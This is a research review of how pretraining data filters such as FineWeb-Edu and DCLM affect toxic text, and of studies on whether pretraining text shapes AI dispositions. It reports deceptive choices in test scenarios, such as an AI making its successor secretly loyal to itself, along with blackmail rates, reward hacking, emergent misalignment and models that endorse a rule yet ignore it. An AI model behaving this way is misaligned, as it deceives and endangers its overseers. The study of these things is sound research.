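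FineWeb-Edu's filter screens out adult content, although nobody designed it to. None of the rubric's five criteria mentions sex, violence or insults, but a sexually explicit page earns almost no points for usefulness in a grade-school lesson. Nothing in DCLM's filter penalises adult text in this way. Adult text does slightly better than average there, possibly because erotic stories share much of their vocabulary with other fiction, which the filter favours, or because people often ask for sexual advice on forums.

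Benchmark scores wouldn't give a corpus builder a reason to remove this material. The mix of topics that Wettig and colleagues found best for HellaSwag contained 2.7% adult text, more than twice the share in the pool. The best mix for MMLU contained almost none.

Adult content is only one kind of toxic text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) uses "toxic" for text that is profane, explicit, insulting or threatening. WebOrganizer would probably label a racist essay as politics and an abusive thread as a comment section. DCLM's filter increases the share of both categories, but those shares don't show whether it keeps the abusive pages in them at the average rate.

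### Older quality filters

The most direct test of whether quality filters remove harmful text used older quality filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters: two lists of offensive words, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers. They ran the filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each, from an August 2024 crawl. They looked only at text that names a person, because they mainly wanted to know which groups of people lose mentions when text is filtered.

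The quality classifiers followed the recipe behind GPT-3's. Each learned to tell 50,000 good documents from 50,000 random web documents. The good documents came from Wikipedia for one classifier and from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, for the other. Stranisci and Hardmeier then checked what happened to the sentences that any of the other five filters had flagged as harmful:

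| Source of good documents | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% |

The figure for the Wikipedia classifier is 93.5% in the paper's text but 90.5% in its table. Both classifiers kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences in general, so the share of flagged text rose by about 6% with the Wikipedia classifier and 26% with the OpenWebText one. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality is not a proxy for safety.

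However, many of the flagged sentences may have been harmless. One word list's most frequent matches included "married to", which is common in biographies. The other list's most frequent match was "dick", and because the sentences were chosen for naming a person, some of those matches will be names such as Dick Cheney. Judging by the removal rates, this second list supplied most of the flags. A classifier trained on Wikipedia would be expected to keep a sentence about whom a politician married, so false alarms could explain some of the apparent preference for harmful text. The toxicity classifiers also agreed poorly with each other, with one flagging only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged.

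These results also may not apply to the two newer filters. The older classifiers kept 85% and 55% of the text, while FineWeb-Edu and DCLM keep about a tenth, so a type of page that passes a loose filter could easily fail a strict one. The filters also define a good page differently. Wikipedia has articles on massacres, pornography and serial killers, and Reddit users link to crime reporting, so a page on such a subject can resemble the older classifiers' good examples. FineWeb-Edu's classifier instead predicts the score Llama would give the page for its usefulness in teaching children.

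DCLM's classifier is closer to the older classifiers. It penalises harmful text only if such text is rarer in its positive examples than on the web. The audit's adult-content row fits this, since the older pattern holds for DCLM but not for FineWeb-Edu.

### Toxic text and text about harm

Keyword filters often confuse pages that encourage suicide with pages that explain how to get help. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) calls text toxic if it promotes or carries out a harm, and topical if it discusses the harm neutrally or tries to prevent it. For example, a history of riots is topical, while a page that stirs up hatred against an ethnic group is toxic.

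The team had GPT-4 Omni label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, FineWeb and C4, an older corpus that Google built from a 2019 crawl. The table gives the share of pages in each category. A page can count under several harms, so the rows for single harms don't add up to the total.

| Label | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
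| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: misinformation and other ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic, total | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, total | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

FineWeb has much less toxic sexual text than Common Crawl, as one would expect from its blocklist of adult sites. But its total share of toxic text is almost the same, because every other kind is more common. The share of text on self-inflicted harm, mostly about extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, is nearly twice as high. Cleaning removes a lot of shopping pages and other clutter, so the remaining prose, harmful or not, takes up more of the corpus.

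These figures describe the text before the educational filter runs. Mendu and colleagues did not audit FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, so we can only guess the effect of the two quality filters from what they favour. FineWeb-Edu's filter strongly favours health and history, and both subjects include a lot of topical text. Its training data therefore probably includes a good deal of text about eating disorders and massacres, mostly written by people explaining them.

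DCLM's filter may be less good at removing toxic text. One of the paper's examples of toxic text is a page of advice on how to make oneself vomit. A teacher would have no use for the page, but it answers a question plainly, and DCLM's classifier learned to score that kind of writing highly. Harmful advice in a helpful tone could therefore pass the filter more easily than an angry rant.

On 491 test pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4 Omni's toxic labels had 87% precision and 79% recall. The team had deliberately filled the test set with harmful and borderline pages, so precision could be lower on random pages, where toxic text is rare. GPT-4 Omni did worst on hate and violence, where it often confused pages that report a hateful statement with pages that endorse it.

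### Safety scores within FineWeb-Edu

There is some direct evidence that FineWeb-Edu still contains unsafe pages. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took the sample of FineWeb pages that Hugging Face had used to train its educational classifier and had GPT-4o-mini rate each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They built a safety classifier from these ratings and applied it to a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. Most pages in the training data scored 0, but the team found enough higher-scoring material to undertake a large project to rewrite it.

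The paper doesn't report what share of FineWeb-Edu received each score. Its chart of the scores covers a sample of FineWeb instead. The rewritten text comes to over 100 billion tokens, but rewriting can make a page much longer, so that total doesn't show how much unsafe text there was.

A score above 0 also doesn't mean that a page is toxic in Mendu and colleagues' sense. The rubric gives a 2 for mild medical advice without a disclaimer, or for a brief mention of political or religious beliefs. One page that the team rewrote was a gallery entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It described the photograph and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. It makes sense for an educational filter to keep pages like this, because the page documents the lynchings without endorsing them and a history teacher might well use it.

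The team used the higher of two classifiers' scores as each page's final safety score, deliberately flagging too much. They had also tried smaller language models as raters, and one gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

### Quality filters and toxic output in 2023

Removing toxic text from the training data may not make a model better behaved. Longpre and colleagues ran the first large set of experiments on this, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile, an older corpus assembled from 22 sources. Their quality classifier, which Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models, compared pages with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a service trained on online comments that people had rated for insults, threats and obscenity.

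Removing low-quality text made models better at the tasks tested, even though it left less training data, but it also made their output more toxic. Removing toxic text made their output less toxic but made them worse at question answering.

The first result makes sense because well-written text can also be toxic. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher quality scores, on average, than documents with low toxicity. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile, but they also contained some of its best text. Novels contain swearing, sex and violence, and a classifier that treats books as good examples isn't trained to reject such content.

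This earlier classifier used different examples of good text than the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters did, so the result isn't evidence about them. It is still a reason for concern about DCLM, whose filter favours fiction, but less so about FineWeb-Edu.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Toxic output from a base model may matter less if post-training can remove it. Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that including some toxic text in pretraining makes toxic output easier to remove. They say a model trained on a lot of abusive text has a clearer internal concept of abuse, which a developer can then suppress.

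Their argument starts from how a network stores concepts. It can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, but it has to store more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another (or points exactly the opposite way). If the direction for toxicity lies close to the one for, say, medical language, pushing the model away from toxicity will also damage its writing about medicine.

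The team first tried this in a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding more examples of them brought their entanglement down towards the average.

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The team trained every version on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4 text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each version twice. The models with 4chan data didn't lose any clean text, but they trained on more text in total. A separate comparison at equal token counts found little difference in MMLU scores, which ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% with 20%.

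The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Their main method was steering, which meant finding the 30 attention heads (components that move information between words) whose activations best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifting those activations away from toxicity while the model wrote. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and DPO, a form of preference learning.

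Each model continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP), and Perspective API scored the continuations. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on data that included 10% 4chan. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. The loss figures are for ordinary web text, and lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
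|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

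Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning.

The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's. DPO showed a similar pattern, reducing toxicity on Toxigen to 27.5 at 10% and 26.9 at 15%, but only to 29.3 at 20%. The team warns that the 10% figure is specific to this model size and amount of data.

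The steering results look better than they are if one ignores loss, because strong steering reduced the 4chan model's general ability far more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). Their toxicity was almost the same on RTP, at 14.3 and 13.3, but on Toxigen the 4chan model was much less toxic, at 8.2 compared with 19.8. The DPO result is more convincing. After DPO, the 4chan model's toxicity on RTP was less than half the clean model's, and its loss was almost no higher.

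The team also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. The difference is 15 out of 200 prompts, which could be chance.

Li and colleagues suggest testing whether the same holds for other traits that matter for alignment. Tice and colleagues ran one such test when they removed text about AI.

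### The case for less harmful text

The opposing view is that a model can't fully unlearn what it read in pretraining, so developers should make the pretraining data safer. The 4chan experiment partly supports this view, since the untreated models became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose to 20%. Longpre and colleagues' results with toxicity filters also partly support it.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture that included FineWeb-Edu, and measured how often harmful prompts got them to produce harmful text. The rate was 44% for a standard base model and 11% for one trained with all of the team's safety measures. After post-training that included safety examples, every model had a rate near zero. But when the team then fine-tuned the models on harmless school maths problems, the standard model's rate rose back to 38.8%, while the rate for the one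 trained with all the safety measures was about 8%.

Those are large effects, but very little of the improvement seems to come from removing text. The team added its measures one at a time, and tested each model after the maths fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | Success rate of harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
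| Plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus articles explaining why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

Tagging unsafe passages during pretraining lowered the rate further, to about 8%. Removing every page that scored above 0 made the model slightly worse on its own. The gains came from text that the team generated with language models to replace or answer the removed pages.

Maini and colleagues argue that the rise to 43.8% happened because a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. This agrees with the 4chan experiment. But filtering by safety score also removes pages that merely discuss a sensitive subject, so the rise may come from losing pages on the history of lynching rather than from losing abuse. The five-point gap may also be partly noise. The paper reports this comparison only for the fine-tuned models, so the filtered model may have been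 safer before fine-tuning.

### Removal by accident

A quality filter only deletes pages. The fall from 44% to 11% therefore provides almost no evidence about FineWeb-Edu, whose makers added no refusals or moral lessons. The row for pages with a safety score of 0 is the closest match because it also involves removal alone, but the match is imperfect. Every row's training data included FineWeb-Edu, so the experiment measures a second round of removal after the educational filter, and that second round took out the topical text that an educational filter tends to keep.

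The 4chan experiment matches less well in both the amount and the kind of text. Adult content differs by only 1.3 percentage points between the two filters' selections, while the smallest step in the experiment was five points. Erotica is also not much like political abuse on 4chan. Even C4, the experiment's clean text, is about 2% toxic by Mendu and colleagues' count, so the clean model also saw some toxic text. Still, the first step, to 5% 4chan, lowered toxicity on RTP after DPO from the clean model's 29.7 to 19.9.

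If that result carries over to smaller amounts and other kinds of toxic text, a base model trained on FineWeb-Edu should produce explicit text less often than one trained on DCLM, but a developer might find it harder to suppress what remains. Testing this would require only two small models, one trained on each filter's selection from the same pool, scored for toxicity before and after the same DPO training.

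## Training experiments that use filtered corpora as the baseline

Experiments on how pretraining data shapes a model's dispositions usually keep the quality filter fixed and change something else in the text. In the most direct test of how writing about AI affects models, Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on DCLM and varied the amount of training text about AI systems behaving well or badly.

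### Four versions of the training text

Each model was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, then midtrained on another 50 billion tokens. Half of the midtraining text was long documents from DCLM, and almost half was ClimbMix. The last billion tokens were multiple-choice questions, which taught the models the format of the test. Training one model took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000.

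The main comparison has four models:

- The Unfiltered model read the text unchanged.
- The Filtered model read the same text without the pages that the team's keyword blocklist flagged. Repeats of other pages from the corpus filled the gap.
- The Misalignment Upsampled model read the unchanged text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI makes a misaligned choice.
- The Alignment Upsampled model read the unchanged text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI makes the aligned choice.

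Language models wrote the almost 15 million synthetic documents, which include science fiction and film plot summaries as well as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. The team added them directly to the DCLM text, so they did not have to pass its quality classifier.

### The test

The team measured misalignment with 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to follow the developers'. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the misaligned action, so random guessing would score 50%.

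Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety, basing 2,671 on articles, essays and podcast transcripts, and 1,503 on a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The synthetic documents cover only the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The textbook questions therefore test whether an effect carries over to scenarios the documents don't cover, although both sets of questions deal with the same general risks.

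Every prompt told the base models that they were an AI. The team used four layouts and both orders of the answers, and averaged the results:

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment Upsampled | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment Upsampled | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate by six points on the article questions and had no effect on the other questions.

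The comparison between the first two rows is the most important one for the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, because the text the blocklist removed came from the web rather than a generator. The model trained on that text chose the misaligned action more often, by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. This is good evidence that something in the removed text affects the model's choices.

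The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the difference between the models. The blocklist also removed many pages that weren't about AI, and random pages from the rest of the corpus replaced them, so the Filtered model was trained on less science and software writing in general. It also gave more undesirable answers than the Unfiltered model on questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The team thinks this is because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and was answering closer to chance. That alone can't explain its low misalignment rates, though, since a model answering at random would have scored about 50%.

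### What survived post-training

People mostly use models after post-training, so the team gave all the models the same instruction tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference learning. It also trained versions that read the synthetic documents only late in training. The "midtraining only" versions read about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining. The "final billion" versions went through ordinary midtraining and then read another billion tokens, half of which were synthetic. The table gives misalignment rates on the article questions:

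| Model | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned documents, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned documents, final billion | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
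| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned documents, final billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the Unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action about 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents throughout. The difference persisted after post-training. On the textbook questions, the rates were 31% and 7%.

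The benefit of removing text about AI shrank much more. The gap between the Unfiltered and Filtered models fell from 14 points to 4 with no system prompt and to 6 with the "harmless" prompt. It was about 10 points when the prompt was only "You are an AI assistant."

The late-insertion results are useful to developers who can't afford to retrain a model from scratch. Adding half a billion tokens of aligned documents at the end of the run worked almost as well, after post-training, as spreading 5.5 billion over the whole run. The comparisons between the late-insertion models and the Unfiltered model are also the cleanest in the study, because these models all started from the same pretrained checkpoint.

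Inserting the misaligned documents late in training left the finished model more misaligned than the Unfiltered one, but spreading them throughout training left it less misaligned, at 21% compared with 34% for the Unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as in the experiment that added 4chan posts to pretraining data. That may be right, but the same model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply near the start of midtraining, before any post-training. The share of misaligned documents in its training data hadn't changed, and the team couldn't explain the drop. With only one run, it is hard to tell a general effect of early exposure from a quirk of this model.

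Post-training raised the rates of the models that had read aligned documents. With no system prompt, the increase was 4 points for the model that had read them throughout, 18 points for the midtraining-only version, and 14 points for the final-billion version. The team attributes the increases to a mismatch between its post-training data on safety, which was mostly about refusing harmful requests, and the scenarios, which are mostly about deception and power-seeking.

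Three other models had misalignment rates below 34% with the same "harmless" prompt: 19% for Llama 2 7B, 13% for OLMo 3 7B and 8% for OLMo 2 7B. OLMo 2 also got its general web pages from DCLM. It differs from the Unfiltered model in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show why its rate was lower, but it does show that a finished assistant trained on DCLM doesn't necessarily have a high rate.

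### Fine-tuning and capability

The alignment gains persisted when the team fine-tuned its finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models' misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels.

The aligned documents changed the models' default behaviour but didn't protect them against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The team fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All of them became broadly misaligned, and none of the four training mixes gave consistently lower rates of misalignment than the others. After training on the financial advice, the Alignment Upsampled model answered a question about ruling the world by recommending "absolute censorship".

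Training on aligned documents lowered capability slightly on average. The finished Unfiltered model averaged 49% across seven benchmarks, compared with 45% for the models trained on aligned documents throughout and 47% for those trained on them late. Scores on some benchmarks fell further, from 85% to 74% on the easier ARC questions and from 66% to 55% on PIQA.

The quality filter may be part of the reason. The DCLM team had tuned its corpus on tests that included these, so almost any added text could lower the scores. But another model, trained on the Filtered text plus the same aligned documents, casts doubt on this explanation. It scored 84% on ARC and 66% on PIQA, but lost 11 points on school maths problems. Since the two models lost points on different tests, ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of the losses.

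In that model, filtering added little to the effect of the aligned documents. Its misalignment rate after post-training was 7% with the "harmless" prompt, two points lower than without filtering.

### Stories about good AIs

Tice and colleagues also tried to improve the model with fiction, which bears on whether the genre of text about AI matters. One collection had 5,219 public-domain books and stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. Another had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character named with an invented special token. The team added each collection during midtraining to a model whose earlier training text they had filtered with the blocklist.

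Both collections lowered misalignment much less than the main synthetic documents did. The team suggests that a model learns less about AI behaviour from each token of fiction because most of the text describes plot, scenery and other characters.

This result suggests that dispositions come more from repeated claims about AIs than from practice at predicting an AI character, but the comparison wasn't fair. The team had written the main documents around the article questions, while the stories were usually set in low-stakes situations that had little to do with the test. A better experiment would use one set of scenarios, each written as both a story and an article.

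### How far to trust the numbers

The team trained each version of the model once. The reported standard errors, mostly one or two percentage points, come from varying the wording and answer order of the prompts, so they don't measure how much a result would change if someone repeated the training. A fall from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be chance, especially when several related models show it too, but the six-point rise from misaligned documents is much less certain.

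The Unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Because the team averaged over both answer orders, answers chosen this way pull a model's misalignment rate towards 50%. The effect is probably small. If a fifth of the answers depended only on position, the model would choose the first option about 60% of the time, near the edge of the range that the team reports for most of its prompts. Its misalignment rate on the remaining answers would then be about 43% instead of 45%.

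The scenarios are also simple, which is a more serious limit. Each is a single question with two answers, and the misaligned one is usually obvious. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. These results confirm that the questions are clear, but they also show that a capable model can score high or low depending on its instructions. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave during a long task with real tools. Models with 6.9 billion parameters are too weak for most tests of that kind.

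Another limitation is that the blocklist is very broad. The team says it is probably unsuitable for training a production model, and a precise filter for stories and essays about misaligned AI might have a different effect.

### What "Unfiltered" leaves out

The name "Unfiltered" means only that Tice and colleagues did not remove text about AI. They describe this corpus as having "natural levels" of discussion about AI, but those levels reflect a selection made to raise benchmark scores. DCLM's quality classifier had already discarded about 90% of its pool, and the blocklist then removed 9.3% of what remained, or less than 1% of the text the classifier started with. Any robot story or AI-risk essay that the classifier discarded was missing from the training data of all four models.

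The comparison is still fair, because the web text in every version went through the same quality filter. The difference between 45% and 31% measures the effect of the text about AI that passed DCLM's filter, all of it from before 2023. That text is probably not typical of what people write about AI online, since the filter seems to favour fiction and forum pages and to cut news.

The Unfiltered model starts from a pretrained checkpoint of the baseline in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether removing text on dangerous biology would keep a model ignorant of it. O'Brien and colleagues trained this baseline on 500 billion tokens of deduplicated DCLM, followed by a 50-billion-token final stage, and called its data "unfiltered" because it still contained that text. Tice and colleagues took the checkpoint from before the final stage and gave it their own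 midtraining.

Reusing the checkpoint saved a lot of computing, but it means the baseline was pretrained in a separate run. Tice and colleagues mention that the models given synthetic documents throughout training received their data in a reshuffled order. This could account for some of the difference between those models and the Unfiltered model, although the late-insertion versions avoid the problem and show similar or larger effects in the base models.

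*Deep Ignorance* also used a control that would have helped the later study. In one version of the final stage, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with pages that contained the same kinds of keywords but that a second classifier had judged harmless. The model lost its knowledge of dangerous biology even though it trained on about as much science as before. A similar version of the AI experiment would replace pages about AI with pages that contain the same keywords but aren't about AI, such as those about electrical transformers or medical agents. If the misalignment rate still fell, the cause would almost certainly be the removal of text about AI.

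### FineWeb-Edu as the control text

FineWeb-Edu plays a smaller part in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, an October 2026 study by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues. They wanted a low-compute way to predict the effects of adding synthetic documents before post-training. Researchers often train the finished assistant on the documents as a shortcut, but this can damage the assistant.

Their alternative, grafting, is to train the base model on the documents, calculate how its weights changed, and add the same change to the finished model. To check this against the real procedure, they further trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open pretrained model, on documents about an AI that cares strongly about animal welfare. They mixed these with an equal number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu, which stood in for ordinary pretraining data. They trained a control model on FineWeb-Edu alone, using more of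 its text in place of the animal-welfare documents. They then gave both models the same post-training on 200,000 examples.

The team built two more models from the finished control. It trained one directly on the documents and gave the other the graft. A language model then judged how strongly each model's answers showed the intended concern for animals, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results are averages over two training runs:

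| Model | Concern for animals | School maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, FineWeb-Edu only | 29 | 82% |
| Documents before post-training | 46 | 92% |
| Documents after post-training | 66 | 3% |
| Graft | 72 | 65% |

Training on the documents before post-training had the intended effect without harming the model's maths ability. Training on them afterwards had a stronger effect but ruined that ability. The graft avoided most of the damage but overstated the effect of the real procedure, so it shows the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

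All the models in the table had read FineWeb-Edu as extra training text, so the study doesn't show what FineWeb-Edu did to them. It also enters the graft in a less obvious way:

grafted model = finished control + (base model after documents and FineWeb-Edu − base model after FineWeb-Edu alone)

The control was trained on extra FineWeb-Edu in place of the documents, so the difference in brackets is the effect of the documents minus the effect of an equal amount of educational web text. If that educational text changed how a model talks about animals, the graft would include the opposite change.

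Nutter and colleagues also tested how long such effects last, using 120-billion-parameter models that another team had trained on generic pretraining text mixed with documents based on a constitution (a written statement of the values a model should have). Before instruction tuning, the other team had reported that the model never blackmailed anyone in a scenario designed to tempt it, compared with 19% for a control trained only on the generic text. After instruction tuning, the rates were 31.5% for the model and 37% for the control, and after reinforcement learning they were 32.5% and 45%. Some of the benefit survived, but far less than in Tice and colleagues' two-choice test.

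### Experiments on other filtered corpora

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They introduced safety material, which Maini and colleagues had made by rewriting harmful pages, at the start of training, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. Until it was introduced, the models read only pages rated as safe. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the material arrived after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and least safe when they never read it. Even the model that never read the safety material was trained on web pages filtered for both educational value and safety.

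In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, whose web pages were selected with a classifier built on DCLM's recipe. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents, each reacting to the preceding text in the voice of an assistant with a fixed set of values. Their comparison model, Vanilla, was trained on the same documents in the same order without the comments, which is a tighter control than reusing an older checkpoint.

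Post-trained models with 3 billion parameters made the risky choice in moral dilemmas about AI 18 percentage points less often if they had been trained on the comments from the beginning. Training on the comments only in midtraining made no difference on these dilemmas, but it did help the models resist attempts to extract harmful answers.

This seems to conflict with the finding that aligned documents work well when added late in training. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Tice and colleagues wrote documents about the same situations as their article questions, and about situations close to those in their textbook questions, whereas Minder and colleagues never trained on anything resembling their dilemmas. Late training could be enough to teach a model what an AI does in familiar situations, while broader values might need longer. Other explanations are possible, because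 the studies also differ in their documents, model sizes and post-training.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) test persistence more harshly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained models on documents about assistants that either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They mixed these documents in equal parts with Dolmino, a training mixture from the Olmo 3 project, and trained a control model on Dolmino alone. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

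When the two motives later conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. After the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed so that profit took priority, the rate fell to 13%. Both versions of the model still talked about the charter in almost the same way when asked.

That result matters for the earlier experiments in two ways. Tice and colleagues' post-training data did not deliberately contradict their synthetic documents, so their 9% doesn't show how well the effect would survive even a small amount of contrary training. And if a model can endorse a rule in conversation but ignore it when carrying out tasks, short questions about what an AI should do may miss the change.

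Two September 2026 studies returned to emergent misalignment, where the aligned documents had failed. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special "quarantine" context, mixed with an equal amount of text that the model had already read in pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice inside that context and tested it outside. Broad misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. But telling the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice worked at least as well, and training on the quarantine documents did not work reliably for a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

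*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, mixed equally with standard pretraining text. The documents did not protect the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to hack its rewards.

The table groups the studies by the general text that their comparison models read:

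| Study | General text | Intervention | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | DCLM, plus ClimbMix in midtraining | Removed text about AI | 6.9 billion | Misalignment rate fell from 45% to 31% |
| Tice and colleagues | DCLM, plus ClimbMix in midtraining | Added documents about aligned AIs | 6.9 billion | Misalignment rate fell from 45% to 9% |
| Nutter and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, as extra training | Added documents about animal welfare | 14 billion | Concern for animals rose from 29 to 46 |
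| Sam and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu with maths, code and synthetic text | Changed when safety material began | 1.7 billion | Base models safest with a start at 20% or 60% |
| Minder and colleagues | Dolma 3 | Added first-person comments on values | 3 billion | Risky choices fell by 18 points |
| Baines and colleagues | Dolmino, as extra training | Added documents about a charter | About 110 billion | 90% followed it, or 13% after a few contrary examples |
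| O'Brien and colleagues, on inoculation | The model's own pretraining data | Tied misbehaviour to a special context | 120 billion | Broad misalignment fell from 41% to 17% |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Standard pretraining text | Presented reward hacking as acceptable | 70 billion | No protection |

The results aren't comparable across rows because each team used its own test. The middle columns are more useful because they show that every team kept the quality filter the same and changed something else.

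For studies that start from a finished or pretrained model, the general text listed in the table is only a small part of what the model has read. Llama 3 models were pretrained on a private corpus that Meta selected partly with its own educational classifier. This applies to *Shallow Beliefs* and to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B to test whether documents about compassion generalise better than questions and answers with similar content. Their baselines were also trained on quality-filtered text, but outsiders can't inspect what the filter removed.

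### Studies that change the filter itself

Some researchers compare models trained on differently filtered text, but they measure other things. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) comes closest. It compares models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters trained on RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and reports a score called "alignment", which there means how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, not whether the model would deceive anyone.

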